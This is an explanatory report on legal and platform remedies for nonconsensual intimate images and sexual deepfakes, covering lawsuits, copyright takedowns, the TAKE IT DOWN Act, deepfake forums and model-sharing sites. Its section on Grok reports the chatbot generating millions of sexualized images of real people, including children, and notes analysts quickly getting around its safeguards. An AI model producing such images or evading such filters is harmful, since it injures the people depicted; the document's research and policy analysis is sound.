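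The law scholar Aziz Huq reviewed Citron's book in the *Michigan Law Review*. His review, *On the Genealogy of Intimate Digital Harm*, agrees with Citron about the harm but doubts that it makes sense to rely on victims to sue. More than three-quarters of cases in state civil courts involve at least one side without a lawyer. Huq argues that a remedy that depends on going to court will mostly help people who can afford to sue, while the public pays to create and enforce it.

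Huq also expects deterrence to be incomplete. Plaintiffs and their lawyers have reason to settle, usually in private, so other people may never learn what the case cost the defendant. A site that makes its money from stolen images may treat lawsuits as a business expense. If respectable platforms remove such images, the trade could concentrate on sites whose operators care least about American courts. A platform could also protect only the kinds of users who are likely to sue. Huq cites a behavioral study by Cardi, Penfield and Yoon that casts doubt on whether the prospect of being sued deters individuals at all, though he notes that this would undermine far more than Citron's proposal.

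Huq's deeper objection is that suits single out a wrongdoer when much of the harm comes from how the internet works. He points to Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who received a flood of threats after someone put her face into a pornographic video. The person who made the video did not send all those threats. Huq blames a business model that rewards whatever holds attention, and a judgment against one poster does not change that model.

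The six cases support Huq's claims about unequal access and about the people who repost images. They can't test his predictions about platforms, since no platform was a defendant. Huq and Citron disagree less than they appear to about suits against individuals, because both think such suits leave most of the problem unsolved. Huq worries that Congress will create a right to sue and then consider the matter settled.

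### What a suit can do without money

A judge can fine or jail someone who disobeys an injunction, so an injunction can be a threat even to a man with too little money to fear a damages award. The sisters in Florida obtained only an injunction against their main defendant.

There is little evidence that injunctions work, but *Doe v. Constant* gives a hint about whether legal action deters the person it targets. The plaintiff's images were disclosed in August 2023, November 2023 and January 2024, and her lawyer sent a warning letter in February. The defendant kept contacting her and secretly photographed her while she testified, but the judge mentions no further disclosure after the letter. Five months is too short to tell whether the disclosures had stopped for good, since the earlier ones came up to three months apart and the defendant had reason to hold off while facing a court hearing.

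An injunction binds the defendant and people acting with him, but it does not affect copies that strangers already have. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, therefore argues in its *State Revenge Porn Policy* that victims should be able to get an order against any website that posts or links to the image. Citron told Angwin that even such an order would not be foolproof, because the image could reappear on another site during the suit.

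A private suit also lets the victim pursue a case without the police's agreement. When Bekah Wells, who later founded Women Against Revenge Porn, reported a former boyfriend in 2010, officers told her that a single posting did not count as harassment. Cooper, the first person to sue under New York City's 2018 law, told Bayles that suing was "empowering" and also very hard.

A court's recognition of the wrong may also deter some misuse, because it can make the defendant's name public without revealing the plaintiff's. The judge in *Doe v. Williams* reviewed the few section 6851 cases in which plaintiffs had asked to use a pseudonym and found that no court had refused. S.S. and D.L. appear in the record by their initials, while the people they sued are named in full in opinions or news stories that anyone can find. An employer who searches for the defendant may learn about the judgment long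 after the plaintiff has given up on collecting it.

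## Audits and logs of notice-and-takedown systems

Notice-and-takedown can remove copies of a picture that an injunction against the original poster would leave on other people's websites. The victim tells a host where a copy is and the host removes it, and neither needs to know who posted it. Researchers can also study takedowns more directly than lawsuits, by posting material themselves, reporting it and timing the response, or by reading the notices that Google and some other companies share with Lumen, an archive at Harvard University.

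### How section 512 works

Congress created the notice-and-takedown system for copyright in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which added section 512 to the copyright statute. According to the US Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the procedure starts when the copyright owner sends the host a signed notice that identifies her work, gives the location of the copy and her contact details, and states that she believes in good faith that the copy is unauthorized. She doesn't need a lawyer or a registered copyright. She swears under penalty of perjury only that she is entitled to act for the owner.

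The host must then remove the material "expeditiously". The statute sets no deadline in hours or days, and the US Copyright Office expects large hosts to move faster than small ones. The host must also promptly tell the uploader about the removal.

If the uploader does nothing, the material stays offline. If he sends a counter-notice, he must identify himself, accept the authority of a federal court, and agree to receive legal papers from the complainant. The host forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material about two weeks later unless she sues the uploader.

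A counter-notice contains the identifying information that a victim who files a John Doe suit may spend months looking for. An anonymous uploader who knows he is in the wrong therefore has good reason to accept the takedown.

The rule that hosts must cut off repeat infringers is the only part of the procedure that penalizes the uploader, and the statute doesn't define how many notices make someone a repeat infringer.

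No host has to obey a notice or search for infringing copies on its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls the safe harbor a "grand bargain" between the creative industries and internet companies. A host that ignores a notice loses the safe harbor, so the copyright owner can sue it, and Section 230 is no defense. The owner would still have to prove that the host was responsible for the infringement. The Supreme Court considered how far such responsibility extends in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose customers shared music.

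Hosts risk little by removing too much. Under Title 17 of the US Code, a host that removes material in good faith is not liable to the uploader for the removal, as long as it notifies the uploader and handles any counter-notice properly.

Only a copyright owner can use this procedure, so a woman can report a selfie but not a photograph of her that her former boyfriend took. If she owns the copyright, she can also use a section 512(h) subpoena to get the information the host has about the uploader. The host may pass her name, email and street address to the uploader, as X does, but a lawyer or other agent can send the notice for her.

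### An audit of X

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether X, formerly Twitter, responds differently to copyright notices than to privacy complaints. X's rules banned nonconsensual nudity, including sexual deepfakes, and called for permanently suspending the original poster.

The researchers used an AI model to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and checked with facial-recognition software and reverse-image searches that the faces matched no real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, for 50 posts in total. They reported the posts from five accounts as copyright infringement and the posts from the other five as nonconsensual nudity, then tracked them for 21 days.

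| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as nonconsensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | Never removed |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

X removed all the copies of any one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals probably reflect about five decisions rather than 25 separate ones. Even with five decisions in each group, a split this clean would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time (2 ÷ 252 ≈ 0.008).

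The researchers also filed the copyright reports a week later and made them longer, because X had asked for more information when they tried a short one. Different staff or software may handle the two kinds of report. X allows consensual nudity, and a moderator can't easily tell whether the woman in a picture agreed to its posting.

But a moderator can't tell who owns a photograph by looking either, and X acted on every copyright claim. Legal liability is therefore the most likely reason X treated the two kinds of report differently. A copyright owner could sue X for ignoring a notice. In 2024 no federal law required X to remove the same picture on the grounds that it was nonconsensual, and Section 230 protected the company if it left the picture up.

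X also seems to have checked the claims very little. The complainants were fictitious, with randomly chosen street addresses. American copyright law doesn't protect pictures made entirely by a machine, so the claims were probably invalid too. Platforms act quickly on copyright notices because they fear liability, which helps victims but also makes the notices easy to abuse.

### Reported links across the web

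Most hosts are not large American companies. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,564 copyright notices about intimate images, covering 70,502 links, and checked daily whether each page was still online and whether Google still listed it.

Only 4 percent of the pages were gone within 48 hours, and 47 percent within 61 days. Google was faster, dropping half of the links from its search results within 11.7 days and nearly all of them within 61 days.

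The figures probably make hosts look slower than they are. Lumen gets its copies of notices mostly from large companies such as Google, and people often ask Google to delist a page only after its host has ignored them, so a host that removed a picture at once would seldom appear in the sample. All but 50 of the notices concerned commercial material, such as videos from OnlyFans performers, so they are weak evidence of how hosts treat a leaked private picture. In a larger set of notices going back to 2012, the sites that people most often reported for private pictures were small.

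Slow removal by small sites fits the liability explanation, because a notice is a threat to a company with American assets but means little to an operator nobody can find. *Reporting Revenge Porn* (De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues, 2021) examined 45 platforms, including some devoted to revenge porn, and could identify the operator's home country for only 31.

### False and automated notices

Google's search service received fewer than 100 takedown requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*, a summary of an earlier article. By January 2024 Google was receiving an estimated 30 million a week, as Li and colleagues report, or about 1.6 billion a year. Much of the growth came from film and music companies that use software to find copies and send notices. The number of requests, like the number of Strike 3's lawsuits, is therefore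 a poor guide to the amount of infringement.

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, checked how many takedown requests were sound. They drew a random sample of about 1,800 from the more than 108 million requests that Lumen received in six months of 2013, and law students reviewed each one by hand. All the sampled requests seemed to come from automated systems.

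Nearly 30 percent of the sampled takedown requests were of questionable validity. One in 25 linked to something other than the work the sender claimed, which implies about 4.5 million such mistakes in the full set. Another 15 percent may not have identified the work or the copy clearly enough. One in 14 raised a question of fair use, the rule that allows some copying for purposes such as criticism. Some senders were still reporting websites that had shut down.

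A questionable request is not necessarily wrong. A request that describes a film badly may still point to a pirated copy, and more than two-thirds of the requests concerned torrent or file-search sites. Google, which was granting 97.5 percent of requests at the time, helped pay for the study but did not direct it or review the results.

Requests to Google's image search looked worse, with 70 percent raising serious questions. However, one person sent 53 percent of all the requests, and those were all probably invalid. Without them, the questionable share drops to about 36 percent (17 ÷ 47). The image search requests are a better guide to what victims of intimate image abuse might send, because most came from individuals and small businesses.

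Uploaders seldom correct these mistakes. The online companies that Urban and colleagues interviewed generally described counter-notices as impractical and rarely used. An uploader can also sue anyone who knowingly makes a false infringement claim, but a company whose software matched the wrong file probably did not know its claim was false.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a US takedown law for intimate images adopted in May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or that the victim suffered harm, and that the image does not concern a public matter. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The crime also covers some threats to publish and "digital forgeries",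 meaning fabricated images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones.

The second part took effect a year later, on May 19, 2026. Websites and apps that mainly host their users' material must give people a way to report intimate images of themselves. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about. The FTC enforces this duty, and victims can't sue platforms that ignore their requests. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation.

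| | Copyright takedown (section 512) | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | The copyright owner or an agent | The person shown or someone acting for her |
| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Other copies | Those that the notice identifies | Known identical copies on the same platform |
| Uploader's way to object | Counter-notice | None |
| Penalty for a false complaint | Damages, if the sender knew it was false | None in the Act |
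| Rule on repeat offenders | Host must close their accounts in appropriate cases | None |
| Who can take a host to court | The copyright owner | The government |

The new law removes the two biggest obstacles for victims by letting them report images whose copyright they don't own, including deepfakes. But a single agency enforces it, whereas the copyright system relies on the threat of lawsuits from millions of private owners.

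If the FTC penalized every failure to remove, a host that earns $1 from a post would have a financial reason to take down any reported picture with more than a one-in-53,000 chance of falling under the law. If the FTC penalized only one failure in 1,000, the threshold would be about one in 53. Weak enforcement would therefore leave more pictures online, both lawful and unlawful.

### The first months of enforcement

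FTC (2026) announced a complaint website when the removal duty took effect. The week before, the agency had sent reminders to Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, among others, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). A day after the deadline, the FTC warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The companies appeared to have no process for requesting removal. The FTC stressed in the letters that it had not formally determined that anyone had broken the law.

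*Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by NCOSE, an anti-pornography group that lobbied for the law, reports the first seizures of internet domains under the Act. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advised victims to contact the agency if a platform missed the 48-hour limit for removing images. The FTC does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet.

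Reporting an image has probably become easier. In 2021, only 7 of the 45 platforms De Angeli and colleagues examined had a reporting option specifically for revenge porn, and a report could take six steps. For Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, journalists checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the law's deadline.

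A reporting form is not enough, though, since X had one in 2024 and acted on none of the 25 reports in the audit. Someone would have to repeat the audit to find out whether the law has changed X's behavior, and that would be harder now because the Act covers identifiable people but not invented ones.

### Free-speech objections and replies

*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that Congress restricted online speech with minimal debate and despite serious First Amendment and due-process concerns. Senator Cory Booker held up the bill in 2024 over vague language and overbroad criminal penalties, then settled for modest changes. The House passed it over the objections of civil liberties groups.

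The Act raises due-process concerns because Congress left out safeguards from the copyright model. Platforms don't have to tell the uploader about a complaint or consider a response, and the Act protects them if they remove a lawful picture in good faith. The criminal provision has an exception for matters of public concern, but the removal duty does not. Someone who dislikes a consenting performer's video or a newsworthy photograph could report it, and the platform would have 48 hours to decide and little reason to refuse. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

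Supporters can reply that a counter-notice would help abusers. If a platform had to restore a picture after two weeks, the victim would have to sue to keep it offline, and takedown is supposed to spare her that. Intimate images are also a much narrower category than copyrighted works, and a moderator can at least see whether the person in a picture is naked. Li and colleagues argue that the First Amendment does not protect such images because they don't involve public discourse. State supreme courts in Illinois, Minnesota and Vermont have upheld criminal laws against sharing them.

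Those courts were considering laws that punish people after a trial. Their rulings don't settle whether the government can require removal based only on an accusation.

The image-search requests suggest that false complaints will be a real problem, though perhaps a smaller one than in copyright. Many of those senders misunderstood what copyright covers, and a woman who reports a naked picture of herself is unlikely to make that kind of mistake. But one person sent more than half of the requests, and a free form with no penalty for lying would be easy for someone like that to abuse. Congress could penalize knowingly false requests and let uploaders object while the picture stays offline, without weakening protection for victims much.

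### Removing a picture and deterring the uploader

In Becker's formula, a lawsuit deters through the sanction and the chance of suffering it. Removal can deter by reducing Y, the offender's satisfaction from the act. If sites removed every such picture within a minute, hardly anyone would see it, and a vengeful man would have little reason to post it even if nobody could identify him and he had no money.

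*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a European Union database to measure how long five major platforms took to remove illegal content of all kinds. Some of it stayed up for weeks or months. In the paper's simulations, removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw the content, but removal after the longer delays it measured did not.

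Suppose that interest in a post halves every 12 hours and that the victim finds it after a day. Immediate removal would prevent a quarter of the views (0.5² = 0.25). If the host took the full 48 hours, removal would prevent less than 2 percent (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016), and the uploader would already have had nearly all the attention the post would ever get.

Removal can still help the victim a great deal. A picture that appears whenever an employer searches for her name can harm her for years after the first burst of views. Taking it down may spare her most of that lasting harm while having almost no effect on the uploader.

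The poster can also upload the picture again after a takedown, and Li and colleagues report that material often reappears on the same site or another one. In a test before their main audit, the X researchers found that reporting one copy of a picture left the others online, even on the same account. Some hosts now block new copies by comparing each upload with a list of "hashes", or digital fingerprints, of pictures that victims have reported, but small edits can prevent a match.

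No study seems to have followed uploaders to see whether a removal made them stop. The X audit could not show this because the researchers ran all the accounts. Lumen's records cover notices, not what the people who posted the material did later. The indirect evidence is discouraging, since Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found deepfake pornography resilient to regulation and to the loss of a major site.

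Suspending accounts could deter some people, such as those who have spent years building an audience or who earn money from it. It is less of a threat to a man who opens an account to humiliate a former partner, because that account took only a few minutes to set up.

The copyright notices in the X audit changed the company's behavior without anyone having to identify an uploader. The company had assets and a known address, and could expect a lawsuit if it ignored the notices. The threat of a lawsuit gave an uploader with a throwaway account almost no reason to stop.

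## Sexual deepfakes before and after new laws and site closures

Researchers can learn more about uploaders from public message boards than from takedown records. People share and request sexual deepfakes on these boards, mostly anonymously or under pseudonyms, and researchers can count the posts before and after a legal change.

### Three sites after a new law and a closure

On April 28, 2025, the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president had already indicated he would sign. A week later MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, shut down. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) puts its membership at more than 650,000. The site's operators blamed a "critical service provider" that had cut it off permanently. Nobody has confirmed that the vote led to the closure.

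Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as a single shock and measured activity on three other sites from November 2024 through September 2025. They do not name two of the sites. Site A is a large forum with a section for fakes of adults who have some public profile. Site B is an image-sharing site where users label their uploads, and one label is "AI-generated". The third is a section of a large anonymous message board where people ask strangers to find or make sexual images. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that section, 86 percent asked for a fabricated image. Requesters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

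The researchers used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the shock. The method resembles the comparison of Sweden with its neighbors, but the comparison group is a weighted blend. For each deepfake section, they looked for a mix of ordinary pornography sections on the same site that had followed the same trend before April 28. If the mix implies 1,000 posts a week in June and the deepfake section gets 1,700, the estimated effect is 700 posts a week. To check whether the result could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis as if the shock had hit each ordinary section in turn, and ranked the real break against the resulting estimates.

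| Section | Typical posts a week | Weekly posts above or below the estimate | Size of the break, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes | 1,500 | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | 880 | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | 210 | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | 470 | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| Message board, requests | 9,900 | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The typical figures are each section's total posts divided by the roughly 50 weeks of data. Posting rose well above the estimate in three of the five sections, and the other two showed no clear change. The number of newly active contributors also rose, by 111 a week on Site A and 11 a week on Site B. The increase on the message board is the least certain, because with only ten sections to rank, any given section would come first by chance one time in ten.

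Some of the new posters probably came from MrDeepfakes, the closed site, though the researchers could not follow individual users. MrDeepfakes had opened a week after a large discussion site banned its deepfake forum in 2018, and many of that forum's members moved there. But migration seems too small to explain all the new posts. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and Site A alone gained more than five times that number. The comparison is imperfect because many posts on MrDeepfakes were finished videos, while a post on Site A may be a single picture or link.

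### What the numbers can't attribute to the law

The House vote and the closure came a week apart, so the study can't separate their effects. If the new law had deterred a tenth of the posters while the closure brought in at least twice as many new ones, the counts would still have gone up.

Posts on Site A also rose above the estimate too early, in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. A deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires websites to assess the risk of illegal content, fell on March 16. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start date back to that deadline, they found almost the same increase, 763 posts a week. Users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one, or something else may have happened in March.

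The ordinary pornography sections are also a questionable comparison because better AI tools make deepfakes easier to produce but do little for people who repost photographs from subscription sites. If a better free video generator had come out that spring, deepfake sections would have grown faster than the others, and the estimated effect of the shock would have included that extra growth. A major site for sharing AI models also banned models of real people that spring, which gave its users a reason to look elsewhere. The message board itself was offline from April 14 to 25 after an incident and came back three days before the vote.

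Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that the Act's passage caused posts to increase on Site B and the message board. Their study's design cannot establish that, but it does provide fairly good evidence against a large deterrent effect on these sites. Swedish internet traffic fell by at least 30 percent overnight when a new law exposed file sharers to identification, and no comparable drop occurred here. The closest to one was on Site B, where "AI-generated" posts were slightly below the estimate until mid-June and then climbed sharply.

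The data end before the Act's removal duty began in May 2026, and they concern a criminal law, not a right to sue. Still, the threat of a civil claim probably wouldn't deter people who were not deterred by possible federal prosecution.

Some forum users explained why they weren't worried. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analyzed 282,154 comments posted on another section of the same message board between June and November 2025. When one user asked whether the new law had led to any arrests, another replied that it had not. A British user believed that celebrity deepfakes were still legal in Britain. Several long-standing members said they kept their most extreme material for encrypted private groups, partly because they thought the law didn't reach them there. So the law influenced where some of them posted.

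### Fifteen million downloads

Many sexual deepfakes are made with AI models that anyone can download. General image generators depict most individuals poorly, so people train small add-ons to reproduce one person's face and body. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 add-ons and other model variants that uploaders to one large model-sharing site had labeled as depicting a celebrity. These were downloaded 14,908,183 times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploaders added almost 2,400 of them in December 2024 alone.

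Hawkins and colleagues hand-labeled more than 15,000 popular models from that site and another one. They identified 2,083 as models of real people, of which 96 percent depicted women, and the models of women accounted for 98 percent of the downloads. "Celebrity" was a loose label, since one target had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These are counts of models of real people, not all of which were for making sexual images. Only about 12 percent of the 2,083 had names that pointed to sexual content, usually because the woman worked in pornography. Among the 34,439, one in seven had the tag "sexy" and very few had "nude". But the main site prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason to leave such words out. The number of images is also unknown, because someone who downloads a model can make one picture or thousands, and nobody else can count them.

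The site later banned models of real people, but they proved hard to recall. Ding and colleagues cite reporting that users saved more than 5,000 of the models and re-uploaded them to another host. In early 2026, Cui, Wu and Zhang examined the explicit models shared in the message board's request section (*From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026). Nearly all came through one archive, and 63 percent had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available for download.

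### Where a few firms or people matter

The services that support these tools are much more concentrated than the users. Ding and colleagues sorted the services into 11 categories, including hosting, payment, advertising, search, app stores and model sharing. They cite an audit by the news publication Indicator of 85 "nudifier" websites. Two infrastructure companies provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and one company's sign-in system worked on 53. Another group found about 100 listings in two app stores for apps that could undress a person in a photo. People had downloaded them 705 million times, though probably not always for that purpose. Both stores removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

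Firms like these could act as gatekeepers, as phone carriers can for robocalls. So could payment and search companies, and in 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to both groups asking them to stop helping sellers of these tools. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed, only five explicitly target technology companies, and most of the rest target the individuals who make, request or share the images.

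Promotion of commercial nudifiers is spread across many users. In six communities on a large discussion site, Medeiros and colleagues found that 1,543 of 17,386 users had mentioned a commercial nudifier. Two-thirds of those had posted referral links, which earn the poster free credits when someone signs up. The typical promoter posted only two or three times, so banning individuals would have achieved little. But in October 2025 the most heavily promoted app changed its terms so that it could cancel rewards, and mentions of the app then fell sharply. Later posts were mostly complaints about lost credits, and some users moved to rival apps.

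The people who make the images and models fall somewhere between. On the model-sharing site, 2,804 people had uploaded celebrity models. About half had uploaded just one, while a single user had uploaded 975, which was under 3 percent of the total. If a victim identified and bankrupted that uploader, everyone else's models would remain, and so would every copy people had already saved of that uploader's models. Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern on the message board, where the most prolific producer made 780 of 24,105 items.

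Medeiros and colleagues think it would be more useful to target the people who teach others. Posts offering instruction made up 1.3 percent of the comments they studied. Of 71 named users who began by chatting or asking questions and later posted images of their own, 40 had earlier interacted with an instructor. The researchers don't report how many users interacted with an instructor but never made anything, so the instructors' influence is uncertain. More than 95 percent of the posts carried no username, so those 71 users may be unusual.

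### A wrongdoer who is harder to reach

Making a convincing sexual fake once took skill, which deterred misuse because few people would spend weeks learning to swap faces in order to humiliate a coworker. According to Cui and colleagues, one photograph is now enough, and some hosted services charge as little as six cents an image. The difficulty used to stop people who would make a fake only if it took very little effort, and now the law would have to deter them.

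The targets have also changed. Cui and colleagues collected the 24,105 items from the message board between January 27 and March 8, 2026, after the new federal crime had taken effect. About 56 percent depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research. Part of the increase comes from the choice of site, because MrDeepfakes allowed only celebrities and this board allows anyone. The software that sorted celebrities from non-celebrities was also only 88 percent accurate in a test on 100 images. Still, requests for fakes of ordinary people outnumbered requests for fakes of celebrities by nearly three to one, which shows what users want when a site doesn't limit them to celebrities.

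Many of these victims will never learn that the fakes exist. Cui and colleagues found that fakes of ordinary people rarely left the thread where they first appeared, and threads on this board vanish within days. In the earlier worked example, half of victims found the post, and the poster's expected sanction was $90. If only one in twenty finds it, the expected sanction falls to $9.

Even a victim who finds a deepfake of herself has fewer clues about who is responsible than one whose real photograph leaked, because anyone who has seen her profile picture could have ordered the fake. If the source photograph came from a private account or a class trip, there are fewer suspects, but still more than one.

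On request boards, two strangers also divide the wrongdoing. One has a grudge against a woman and supplies her photograph, and the other makes the image without knowing who she is. She may have reason to suspect the first but won't know who the second is. Requests often fail, at least on the section that Medeiros and colleagues studied, where they could match only 62 of 17,702 requests to a reply with an image. Their software missed some replies, so the true share is probably higher, but most people who ask apparently have to learn to make the images themselves or pay a service.

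A person who runs a downloaded model on his own computer leaves no record of an account, prompt or payment with any provider, so a subpoena to the model's developer would produce nothing about him. If he never shares the picture, nobody else will know that it exists, and no civil claim for disclosure would arise. If he does share it, the search for him would start with the website where he posted it, as with any anonymous image.

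It isn't clear how many people make deepfakes on their own computers. Cui and colleagues used detection software to guess which model had made each fully synthetic image and each video. The software attributed roughly 58 percent of the images and 74 percent of the videos, possibly more, to freely downloadable models. Some people run those models on rented remote computers, and some websites run them for customers, so the figures don't measure local use exactly.

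### The records that hosted tools keep

Users of hosted tools are often less anonymous than they think. A service that runs the model on its own servers receives the photograph and sends back the result, so it can log both, along with the user's IP address. If the user signs in with an account he also uses elsewhere, the account provider may be able to link him to the service, and so may his bank if he pays by card. Even the message board where most users post without a name logs their IP addresses, according to Medeiros and colleagues.

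*Grok'd*, by the research group CIR, examined requests made to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, during a single hour on January 7, 2026. Shortly afterward, X, the social network that xAI owns, restricted Grok's image feature to paying subscribers. Many people saw this as charging for abuse, but CIR pointed out that it also made users traceable, because someone who has given billing details can't easily open a new account after a ban. X also accepts cryptocurrency, which weakens this point, though casual users are unlikely to go to that trouble.

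CIR looked up the 20 accounts that had made the most requests. Only six dated from 2025, so most were not throwaway accounts opened for the purpose. CIR found at least a rough location for 16 of the 20, across about a dozen countries, including Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia and Spain. Only four or five appeared to be in the United States. An American victim could therefore learn who altered her picture and still have no practical way to sue him.

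Records also help identify offenders only if someone requests them. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, was among the women whose pictures Grok users altered. She told Fortune (2026) that limiting the feature to subscribers left victims to report offenders and the police to track them down. To sue, a victim would have to subpoena X and then perhaps a bank, and could face the usual problems of foreign services and deleted logs. Hosted tools therefore raise the chance of identifying users much more at established companies than at obscure ones.

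### Grok in January 2026

A company that runs a tool on its own computers can also change what every user can do with it. Grok has a public account on X that replies to requests, and in late December 2025 users began asking it to undress people in photographs that others had posted. On December 31 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days starting then, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

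They conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of them, or 41 percent, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at about three million because it included men and children and counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. The Center based its estimate on a sample of 20,000 images, of which 12,995 were sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which implies more than 23,000 overall. Because that count is so small, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone.

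Neither count shows how many people had agreed to have their pictures altered, and most of the pictures were milder than those on deepfake forums. But the scale was new. By comparison, MrDeepfakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

X restricted the feature to subscribers on January 8 and 9, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. On January 14 the company said it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found people in minimal attire in 53 percent of 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December and New Year's Day. By January 13 and 14 the share was below 10 percent, according to AI Forensics' follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Even if the total number of images had stayed the same, that would mean about 80 percent fewer such pictures, and the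 total had fallen too.

Some of the drop may be a fad ending, since a joke that spreads in a day can also fade in two weeks. The second sample dates from around the day X announced its filter, so the subscription rule and earlier, unannounced changes may have caused much of the drop. Still, no lawsuit or prosecution of individual users has come close to an effect this large and this fast. The change took away the means of making the images rather than deterring users in the strict sense, and it did so without identifying any of them.

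The restrictions initially covered only Grok's account on X. Its separate app and website still made sexual images, which AI Forensics found were far more explicit, including full nudity and sexual acts. On the day the subscription rule took effect, CIR's analysts found two ways around the safeguards in 15 minutes. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that still found explicit images on Grok in June.

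Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations into the company, Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, and, as Ding and colleagues note, Apple threatened to remove it from the App Store. The European Union's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce the ones it had, since the European Commission was already investigating Grok under its law on online platforms. Regulators can use the ban or the platform law against a company that runs a tool, but they have no company to pursue when someone runs a model he saved to his own computer years ago.

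## Whom victims can sue when AI tools are misused

European regulators can act against a company that runs an undressing tool. American victims can sue several parties besides the person who made the picture, and the best-known suits of 2026 named the company behind the tool. The table compares six kinds of defendant. No study has measured how these suits affect behavior, so the last column is a judgment based on theory and on past experience with robocalls, file sharing and real intimate images.

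| Defendant | Main legal route | Can the victim find them? | Can they pay? | Likely effect of suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who makes or requests the image | State laws; a federal claim if the DEFIANCE Act passes | Sometimes, if a hosted tool kept records | Seldom in full | Some deterrence of people the victim knows |
| Person who reposts it | The same | Seldom | Seldom in full | Little |
| Host | Copyright claims; Section 230 blocks most others | Usually, except abroad | Large ones can | Faster removal |
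| Maker of an undressing tool | Consumer law and new state statutes | Often hidden abroad | Varies | Some closures, some moves |
| Maker of a general model | Product liability, negligence, child-exploitation statutes | Yes | Yes | Stricter defaults for every user |
| Publisher of downloadable models | The same, mostly untested | Companies yes, hobbyists seldom | Varies | Safer future releases, no effect on saved copies |

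### Users

Under the DEFIANCE Act, a person shown in a sexual deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared it, asked for and received a copy, or kept a copy in order to pass it on. The defendant must have known that she did not consent, or recklessly ignored whether she did. Semblen's congressional position tracker, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, gives the damages as $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead recover her actual losses and the defendant's profits, and a judge could add punitive damages and legal fees. She would have ten years to sue from when she discovers the image or turns 18, whichever is later.

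The Senate passed the bill on January 13, 2026, but the House had not voted on it by late November. Paris Hilton, the hotel heiress and television personality, returned to the Capitol that month to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). If the House doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again in both chambers.

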